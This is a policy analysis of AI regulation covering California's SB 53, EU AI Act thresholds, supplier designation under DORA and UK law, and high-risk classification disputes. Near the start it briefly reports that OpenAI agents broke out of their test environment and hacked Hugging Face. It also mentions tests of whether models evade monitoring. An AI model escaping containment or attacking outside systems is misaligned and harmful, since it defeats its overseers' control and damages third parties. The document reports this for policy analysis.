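California requires less of developers than the EU does. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it sets no specific safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But SB 53 goes further than any product-based rule in one respect, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, even before any customer has bought anything.

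The law's first serious test came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model when it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither. Duties that apply regardless of how a model is used still depend on the law defining harm correctly.

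In November 2026, advisers to California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If adopted, these proposals would bring California's rules closer to Article 55 or take them beyond it.

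### Whether model duties reach biased hiring

The AI Now brief used résumé screening as an example, so biased hiring is a fair test of the law that followed. Suppose the model behind a résumé-ranking tool gives lower scores to résumés that mention a women's football club. Under Annex XI, which sets the contents of the technical documentation, the laboratory must, "where applicable", describe its methods for detecting identifiable biases in its data. The laboratory does not have to test for this particular bias or remove it.

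Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, adds only limited protection against bias. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and small models without them have the same bias. The AI Office could argue that wide use alone makes a model's bias a systemic risk, since systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and a bias that spreads through hundreds of hiring tools affects many people. That argument would be hard to win, and discrimination is not among the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess.

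A model that drops the word "not" escapes the Act's accuracy requirement, Article 15, for a similar reason. The article applies to high-risk systems, and the level of accuracy it demands depends on the system's intended purpose, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. A model with no intended purpose therefore has no accuracy standard to meet.

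Frohnapfel and colleagues also describe a kind of unfairness that a laboratory could not find by examining its model alone. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people, so one might reject an applicant whom the other would have selected for an interview. The researchers propose comparing several similarly accurate models' predictions for each person and telling deployers where they disagree. This comparison is possible only after someone has decided what the models should predict.

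The hiring firm can act as well as the laboratory. It could strip names and club memberships from CVs before sending them to the model, and check whether men and women with the same qualifications get the same scores. It will probably miss subtler cues, though good information from the laboratory would help it find them faster. Gebru and colleagues accepted that downstream firms should answer for the context in which they apply a model, so this corrects their strongest claim but does not affect most of their argument. The Parliament's duty to examine training data for bias would have suited this case better than anything in the final chapter on models. The current model duties do little about biased hiring. The high-risk rules for the hiring firm start in December 2027, and until then an applicant has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

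### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Model-based rules are easier to justify for the most dangerous capabilities, but they depend on identifying the right models. Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using thresholds only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, through notification and then testing, and advised regulators to update them and add other measures over time.

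New figures from Anthropic make updating more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed how much compute its recent models had used. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). The figure covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by an Anthropic employee. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

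California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore appear to fall below it and to need no transparency report, although they are among the most capable in the world. The company itself is presumably still covered, since "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold. A rival that never exceeded it would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

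The EU's threshold is ten times lower and works better for now, since no published figure places a leading Claude model below 10²⁵. But the margin is shrinking as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, well under the EU's threshold.

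Meanwhile, the same threshold will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Raising the threshold would fit the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, but it would fit the underlying worry about dangerous abilities less well. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, and if efficiency keeps improving, models with that ability will need less compute each year. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, but the efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, so no single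 threshold will both single out the most advanced models and cover the dangerous ones for long.

Other single measures have similar problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital cites Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what finished models can do, including whether they can evade monitoring, with review by independent evaluators.

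The AI Act already allows for much of this. Compute only creates a presumption, Annex XIII lists other evidence, and the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. In California, the legislature would have to change the threshold. The EU's weakness is practical. The Commission has to notice a capable model below the threshold and build a case for designating it, whereas providers themselves notify the Commission of models above it.

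### A biology model outside the category

Designation is also limited because the Commission can apply it only to general-purpose models, and some capable models may not be general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible example, EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model ESM3. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest of its three versions, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the company offers the larger two, with 7 billion and 98 billion, only through an API.

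Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that obtaining materials and a laboratory remains a serious obstacle. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Whoever is right, a more dangerous successor would raise the same legal puzzle.

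The Act can be read either way on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. ESM3 can go into many downstream products, and under Recital 98 a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII also names biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not settle whether many tasks within one science amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 would not count as general, because their test requires a model to generate language. The stated reason is that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also list models of weather patterns or physical systems as outside the category.

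Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They suggest that, in the short term, the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate the model under Article 51. They would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement or by counting models that do many tasks within a specialised field. Amending the Act so that a model can be classified as having systemic risk without being general-purpose would be more thorough, but it would take a full legislative process. Export controls and biotechnology law could cover some of the gap.

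The guidelines may be harder to repair than the paper implies. It gives the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the 10²³ threshold, but that figure is very unlikely to be right. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (units of training data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, this gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, dropping the language requirement alone would bring in the largest model, which EvolutionaryScale already keeps behind an API with safety filters, but not the smallest, which anyone can download.

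## The case for treating shared suppliers as critical infrastructure

Rules on uses apply to one product at a time, and rules on models apply to one model at a time, so neither shows how many organisations depend on the same company. People who hold the third view worry about that dependence. Suppose a thousand banks, hospitals and water companies use one laboratory's API to summarise emails and sort complaints. Each use is minor, and the model may have no dangerous abilities. But if the API fails for a day, they all lose the tool at once, and some will no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand. A faulty update could be worse, because the tools would keep running and people might not notice the wrong answers for weeks.

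Governments already treat electricity grids and payment networks as critical infrastructure. They regulate a power station strictly because so many people rely on it, whatever each customer uses the electricity for. A regulator taking this approach to AI would ask who would suffer if a supplier failed and how quickly its customers could replace it. The supplier would then have to test its backups, report incidents and manage changes carefully. A firm selling a hiring tool built on its model would keep its own duties.

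### The AI Act's narrow infrastructure category

The AI Act's category for critical infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III, is much narrower than its name suggests. It leaves out hospitals and banks, and the European Commission would count a system only if a member state has identified its user as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. This 2022 law covers organisations that provide essential services, such as drinking water or cloud computing.

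The system must also be a safety component. For infrastructure, the Commission interprets this strictly to mean that the system must directly protect people or property from physical harm, for example by stopping a machine when it detects a dangerous condition. Software that only informs staff, organises their work or saves money does not count.

The control-room translation tool is in the category because it helps keep public transport safe. Software that handles trouble tickets (fault reports) for a cloud provider or a telephone network is not, because the Commission sees it as a way to improve service. One general-purpose model could do both jobs. If a ticketing tool misread the first reports of a failing network, a city's residents could be unable to call an ambulance for longer. But that harm would come through a delay in someone else's repair, and the Commission counts only direct protection.

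Tools used solely for cybersecurity are also excluded, because one of the Act's recitals distinguishes cybersecurity components from safety components. The Commission's examples include software that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders, even though an intruder it misses might black out a region. The exclusion makes more sense in product safety law, which is mainly about products that malfunction, than in a law about keeping the power on.

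The Commission also considers a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes. It grants that a malfunction could mislead grid planners and electricity traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. It still leaves the system out because the link to the harm isn't direct. Supporters of supplier-based law worry mostly about indirect harms like this one.

The Commission tells providers to consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. This is sensible for a single plant, but the backup is less independent than it seems if it and the main system both send their requests to the same AI laboratory. The draft also treats linked components as one system, so that a provider can't split a high-risk tool into harmless-looking parts. But it has no rule for counting together unrelated tools from different firms that share a model. As a result, the AI system that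 controls a cloud data centre's fire alarm can be high-risk, while a model served from the same data centre is not, even if thousands of companies depend on it.

Adding laboratories to Annex III would do little for a customer whose supplier has gone offline, because the high-risk duties concern how well a system performs its intended purpose. Financial law offers a closer model for this problem.

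### How financial regulators designate suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks. It also lets regulators directly supervise the most important suppliers, which the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities choose together.

To decide which technology suppliers are critical, the European Supervisory Authorities begin with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assess a supplier's systemic importance, its role in its customers' critical functions and how easily customers could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A supplier that they consider critical can object before they decide. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 suppliers,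 including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) adds that the list covers data centres, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology.

UK financial services legislation lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The first designations, which covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury estimates that two-thirds of British firms rely on those four, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg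 and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| | EU (DORA) | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Technology suppliers | Any supplier, technological or not |
| Main test | Systemic importance, role in critical functions, difficulty of replacement | Disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Named by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Regulators' powers | Information requests, investigations, inspections, recommendations, some financial penalties | Binding rules, public censure, conditions on services, bans on supplying financial firms |
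| Specialist AI laboratories named | None | None |

A supplier on the UK list must follow rules on governance, supply chains, cyber resilience, changes to its services and incident reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). It must also submit a self-assessment and attend a review meeting each year (Linklaters, 2026). The rules on changes would matter most for an AI laboratory. They would give a regulator grounds to ask how the laboratory tests an update before it reaches every bank at once, which neither the hiring firm nor the recipe app is in a position to ask.

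The UK regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that a supplier provides to finance, so they would not examine whether a model scores loan applicants fairly or what happens to the hospitals that use it. In the EU, the overseer mainly issues recommendations. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the overseer's control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank can't excuse an outage on the grounds that a regulator was overseeing the supplier.

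### Why no laboratory is on either list

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list. Google is a partial exception, because it makes the Gemini models and its cloud business is on both lists. But the UK designation covers only specific systemic services, so it doesn't automatically put Gemini under supervision.

In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee thought the authorities' approach to AI was exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Maddock-Jones in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The Treasury has since designated the cloud providers, but as of early December it had not designated any specialist AI company.

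The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* pointed to a consortium of public bodies and companies that is studying risks including the concentration of model suppliers. Regulators will also have better data from March 2027, when British financial firms must start sending them a yearly register of their important suppliers. The regulators expect to use these registers when recommending designations. Without this data, they could not easily apply the test to laboratories, since many banks use a model through another company's software and have no contract with the model's maker.

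The EU supervisors seem closer to a decision. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation or timetable.

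For now, the supervisors work through the laboratories' customers. On 31 July 2026 they issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most advanced models. In it, they ask financial firms to keep an inventory of their technology, including APIs and AI components, assess how its parts depend on one another, and prepare for failures that hit several systems together. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that the statement creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers, but that they should expect customers to ask about model limitations, subcontractors and continuity plans. DORA also requires financial firms to include some protections in their technology contracts, such as audit rights, incident notices and termination rights.

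A large bank may get good answers that way, but a small insurer has little bargaining power with a laboratory that serves millions of customers. No customer can see how many others would compete for spare capacity in an outage, whereas a regulator that supervises the laboratory directly could find out.

### The Mythos meeting and a different kind of shared risk

Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called a short-notice meeting on 7 April 2026 with the heads of several large banks to discuss a single AI model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the danger and were protecting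 their systems. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, and people familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence signalled concern about systemic risk.

The officials were worried about attackers, who could attack a bank even if it had never bought anything from Anthropic. Designating Anthropic as a critical supplier would therefore have addressed a different problem. The danger they feared comes from what the model can do, so it is closer to the one that motivates the model-based rules.

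The danger was still worse because the banks use the same few operating systems and browsers. One newly discovered flaw can expose all of them, and only the software's maker can properly repair it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports similar concerns in Europe, with calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act when big technology companies repair software slowly or poorly. Those companies' clouds are on both lists of critical suppliers, but their operating systems and browsers mostly fall under other laws.

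Anthropic also gave Mythos to a small group of companies first, including JPMorgan Chase, so they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. This was probably wise, but it meant a private company decided which banks could start working on their defences early. A bank can depend on a laboratory in this way even if it doesn't use the laboratory's models in its daily business.

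### Evidence that organisations would fail together

The case for designating laboratories needs evidence that many organisations rely on a few of them and that a failure would spread. The best figures on reliance come from a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated most important, the share rose from 35% to 53% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

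Firms also know less about the systems they buy than the ones they build. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Forty per cent rate their critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to within three years.

These figures show a growing reliance on suppliers in general, but not whether firms depend on a few laboratories or many small vendors. An earlier edition of the survey did measure concentration. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that in 2024 the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named but only 44% of the model providers. Models were thus much less concentrated than cloud services, though these figures are two years old and count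 direct suppliers. If several software vendors build on one laboratory's model, the market may look more varied in the survey than it is.

Outages provide clear evidence of how much firms depend on technology suppliers in general. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2025 a cloud outage disrupted many financial firms at once, and Morrison Foerster says this showed how much British finance depends on a few suppliers.

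AI services fail too. ChatGPT was unavailable or slow for many users for much of 10 June 2025, but this seems to have been mainly an inconvenience. No failure of a single laboratory's model has stopped payments or closed hospital wards. Designating laboratories would be a precaution, based on how quickly firms are adopting their models and on what has happened with cloud services.

Models can also fail together while online, by making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar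 errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it sounds. Good models should sometimes agree on "errors" because question writers include plausible wrong answers, and a few questions on any leaderboard have the wrong answer marked as correct. Multiple-choice tests also differ greatly from work such as running a water company. The résumé task is closer to real use. If one model misreads an applicant's CV and most employers' models share the weakness, applying elsewhere will help the applicant less than it should.

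Correlated errors are evidence for supplier-based law, but they also create a problem for it. Regulators designate suppliers one at a time, and each supplier could pass every resilience test even if all their models made the same errors. Requiring firms to use two suppliers would protect them well from outages, but less well from mistakes that both suppliers' models make.

### Extending the idea beyond finance

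The third view applies to hospitals and utilities as much as banks, but DORA and the UK regime cover only finance. In October 2026 the UK government proposed to go further by amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the change, says that if an energy company or a data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused.

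Much would depend on the details, which the government left to secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. For instance, an electricity firm that runs its own copy of a model with published weights could keep using it during an outage at the model's developer. Treating that developer as a supplier would make sense as a way to address flaws in the model, but very little sense as a way to prevent a loss of service.

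### Objections to designating laboratories

One objection is that customers can easily switch models. A company that uses one laboratory's API can often move to another's by changing a few lines of code, whereas moving a bank's records between clouds can take years. The 2024 survey partly supports this objection, since model suppliers were less concentrated than clouds. A supplier that customers can easily replace is also less likely to meet DORA's test.

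Changing the code is easy, but a bank that has tuned its instructions to one model must also check that another gives acceptable answers, and it may need internal approval for an important use. If the largest laboratory failed, its customers would all look for a replacement at once, and its rivals might not have enough computing power to serve them. A firm is much safer if it has tested a second model in advance or keeps a downloaded one on its own servers. Regulators could require financial firms to take one of these precautions without designating any laboratory, which is probably the best argument against designation.

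Others object that the UK and the EU already supervise the clouds on which the models run. A bank that buys a model through Amazon's cloud has a contract with Amazon, and the UK rules require Amazon to manage the risks in its own supply chain. This covers problems such as power cuts and failed servers, but it covers the model itself less well. A laboratory's update can make a model worse at reading insurance claims while the cloud runs perfectly, and the cloud provider can neither inspect the training nor reverse the change. Some laboratories also sell directly to financial firms.

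Smith objects that oversight could slow access to the best models. Britain has no developer that competes with the leading American and Chinese laboratories, and it needs their latest models for cyber defence, among other things. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. This is a real disadvantage, but supplier designation can't have caused it, since neither jurisdiction has designated a specialist laboratory. It is unknown whether designation would add to the delays.

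Designation could also entrench the companies it covers. Banks may treat a supervised supplier as the safe choice, even though the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation. AI companies' interest in joining the EU framework is consistent with this concern, although they may simply prefer one supervisor to hundreds of customer questionnaires. Compliance costs reduce the advantage of designation, because only designated suppliers bear them. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of their oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If designated suppliers have to pay, smaller rivals will gain a slight price advantage.

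Both regimes are too new to show which effect is stronger. The UK has supervised its first four suppliers for less than five months, and all four were already dominant. The government expects the number of designations to remain small. That keeps the burden on new companies low, but only the largest laboratories are likely to be able to tell customers that a regulator supervises them.

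## Whether a provider can exclude high-risk uses by saying so

Even if a laboratory were designated a critical supplier, whether its chatbot is a high-risk system under the AI Act would still depend on the chatbot's intended purpose. An employer who pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five is using it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The provider has to meet the high-risk requirements if hiring is one of the chatbot's intended purposes. Otherwise, any such duties fall on the employer.

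A provider can try to keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category simply by stating in its terms that customers may not use it for hiring. In 2022, EU governments were willing to accept something like this. The European Commission now proposes to accept such a statement only if it is consistent with everything else the provider tells its customers, and software companies oppose the proposal.

### The Council's exemption of December 2022

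The Council's negotiating position on the AI Act, adopted on 6 December 2022, kept the French presidency's idea of applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that "may be used" in high-risk ways. But Article 4c exempted any provider that had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system.

The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it. A company selling a translation engine to a few dozen publishers could probably have met these conditions, but the maker of a popular chatbot would have struggled, because any company with millions of customers has good reason to think some of them will ignore the terms.

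Negotiators replaced both the rule and the exemption with the chapter on models. A trace remains in Article 25. If a provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over documentation to a company that does so anyway.

Both sides can use this history. Legislators dropped the exemption, which suggests that they didn't want a provider's statement to decide the matter. But they also dropped the rule that applied the requirements to a system because of how someone might use it, and without that rule the exemption had no function. Only the general test of intended purpose remained, and the Commission has had to explain how it applies to a product sold for nearly any use.

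### Paragraph 12, clause by clause

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines applies if the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". An assistant advertised for any task at work would meet that description, but a recipe app would not, even if a user could get it to write a cover letter.

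The materials must also fail to "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". A provider can therefore stay out of the high-risk class by limiting the system to certain functions, or by keeping it general and excluding the listed uses, as long as it does so throughout its materials. If it does neither, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, even if the provider never considered a use such as hiring. The provider has to work this out before launch, when it may know little about how customers will use the system.

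The Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The role of this sentence is unclear. "In particular" usually introduces the clearest cases of a rule, so the sentence may only mean that there is more reason to classify a chatbot as high-risk if it ranks CVs well than if it can barely read them. Read on its own, though, the sentence seems to mean that a system becomes high-risk because of its abilities.

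Under the last part of the paragraph, "merely asserting" in the terms of service that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. If a company's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment, but its website features a retailer that used it to choose Christmas staff, the exclusion would be ineffective. This seems right, since far more customers see the website than read the terms.

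According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the draft guidelines effectively create a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has taken clear and coherent steps to exclude them in all the relevant documents. The law firm thinks this requirement may be hard to meet.

### The software industry's objection

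The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, wants the Commission to rewrite the paragraph. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) mainly argues that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. A good chatbot can attempt almost any listed use that involves reading and writing, and anyone can foresee that some employer will ask it to. If every feasible and foreseeable use counts as intended, the provider's actual intention no longer matters. BSA adds that providers cannot technically block every such use, so the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems would collapse. It also thinks that so large a change should not be made through guidance.

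BSA's technical point is stronger because the Commission treats a recruiter's CV tool as high-risk but not an applicant's. A general chatbot receives much the same text from both. To be sure of stopping recruiters, the provider would also have to turn away applicants, who would lose a useful service that the law is not meant to restrict.

High-risk classification also has heavy consequences for a general product. The provider would have to show suitable accuracy for every listed purpose attributed to the system, from marking essays to assessing benefit claims. Few of the technical standards for doing so exist yet. According to the European Parliament briefing on the Act, a standard on quality management came out in October 2026, while the other high-risk standards were still under development.

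BSA would put the responsibility on whoever chooses the high-risk use. In its response to the Commission's consultation, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that providers may be unable to see or control what their customers do, and that a customer who uses a general-purpose system for a listed purpose has changed the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. But BSA is assuming that the listed purpose wasn't already intended, which is the point in dispute. If hiring was already among the chatbot's intended purposes, an employer who uses it for hiring hasn't changed its purpose.

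BSA's two remedies also have problems. In September it asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. But the sentence before it would still make a broadly presented system high-risk if the provider set no consistent limits. Because that sentence doesn't mention capability, deleting the later one might even make the rule broader. In July BSA had gone further, asking that a system stay outside the high-risk class if its provider presents it as general-purpose and clearly not designed for specific high-risk uses. A company could then advertise an assistant for all office work, add that it was not designed specifically for hiring, and have no high-risk obligations when employers used it to hire.

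The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider can expect but that lie outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they manage risks. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues that if foreseeable uses fall inside the intended purpose, as paragraph 12 seems to suggest, it becomes hard to say what counts as misuse. DIHK also doubts that a company can list every future use in advance. It asks for sample wording, examples on both sides of the line and a checklist of the minimum information a provider must give.

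*Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that other business groups had similar worries about general-purpose AI when the consultation closed on 23 July.

### The case for paragraph 12

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas argues that paragraph 12 covers a system whose provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses. He calls the industry's argument that the paragraph makes every capable system high-risk a straw man. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice and has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

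He is right about this, at least as a reading of the paragraph's main rule. Suppose two companies sell chatbots with identical abilities. One advertises its chatbot for any task, while the other rules out hiring, credit and the other high-risk uses in all its documents. Only the first chatbot would be high-risk under the rule, though a test based on capability would have to classify both the same way.

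Dantas also rejects the claim that providers can't constrain their models. ChatGPT learned enough from its training data to explain how to make a bomb, he argues, but OpenAI trained it to refuse, so the companies already know how to restrict what a model will do. In his view, a provider can meet the high-risk requirements for the relevant parts of its system or for the whole system, or it can build a version that prevents high-risk uses, but it can't sell an unrestricted product and ignore the requirements. He would prefer companies to argue about particular uses on their merits. Letting a model grade students has real problems, for instance, but he thinks careful use could be fairer than current practice, and the Act allows the Commission to amend its list of high-risk uses.

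Dantas asks for more than paragraph 12 does. He wants "a real exclusion", with the model trained to refuse, but the paragraph only requires limits to be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", which is a requirement about documents. BSA also reads too much into the paragraph when it complains that a provider must prevent every high-risk use. As the paragraph is worded, a company could comply by removing recruitment from its website and prominently banning it in all its materials, without changing the model. The burden on the industry would be much lighter than BSA fears, but job applicants would also get much less protection than Dantas hopes.

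The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, is closer to BSA on one point. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, it notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk when someone deploys them, even if the original provider did not intend the high-risk use. It wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer who changes the purpose takes on the provider's duties. CDT Europe also wants several high-risk categories widened, so its request suggests that even people who favour a broad high-risk class expect deployers to bear some of the responsibility.

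### What the definition of intended purpose supports

The Act defines a system's intended purpose, including the "specific context and conditions of use", by what the provider states in its own materials and advertising. The definition names the provider, although DLA Piper considers that the user of a general-purpose system sets its purpose. How well the definition supports paragraph 12 depends on what the provider has said.

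| What the provider tells customers | Result under paragraph 12 | Support in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises the chatbot for choosing staff | High-risk | Strong |
| Advertises it for choosing staff but forbids this in the terms | High-risk | Strong |
| Advertises it for any task and says nothing about hiring | High-risk, especially if it can rank applicants | Disputed |
| Advertises it widely but rules out hiring in all materials | Not high-risk because of hiring | Strong |

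The dispute is about providers that say nothing about high-risk uses. BSA can point to the words "specific context", because a provider that promises help with any task has not specified hiring or any other use. The Commission then has to "deem" an intention that the provider never expressed. The Commission itself accepts that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a listed use.

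On the other side, "any task" in ordinary English includes hiring, even if the provider never mentions hiring. Under Recital 85 of the Act, general-purpose systems may also be used as high-risk systems by themselves, so legislators did not think that generality alone kept a product out of the high-risk category. The Commission probably has the better argument where the advertising is aimed at employers, and a weaker case where a company offers a chatbot to the public with hardly any description.

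It is harder to say whether a ban holds when the provider knows that customers ignore it. Under the Council's 2022 text, that knowledge could have defeated the exclusion, but the present definition has no such condition. If a provider forbids use for hiring in all its documents and thousands of employers use the system for hiring anyway, their use is foreseeable misuse and the system stays outside the high-risk class. An authority could argue that a ban the provider never enforces does not reflect its real intention, but the authority would then be relying on more than the provider's documents.

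### The election example

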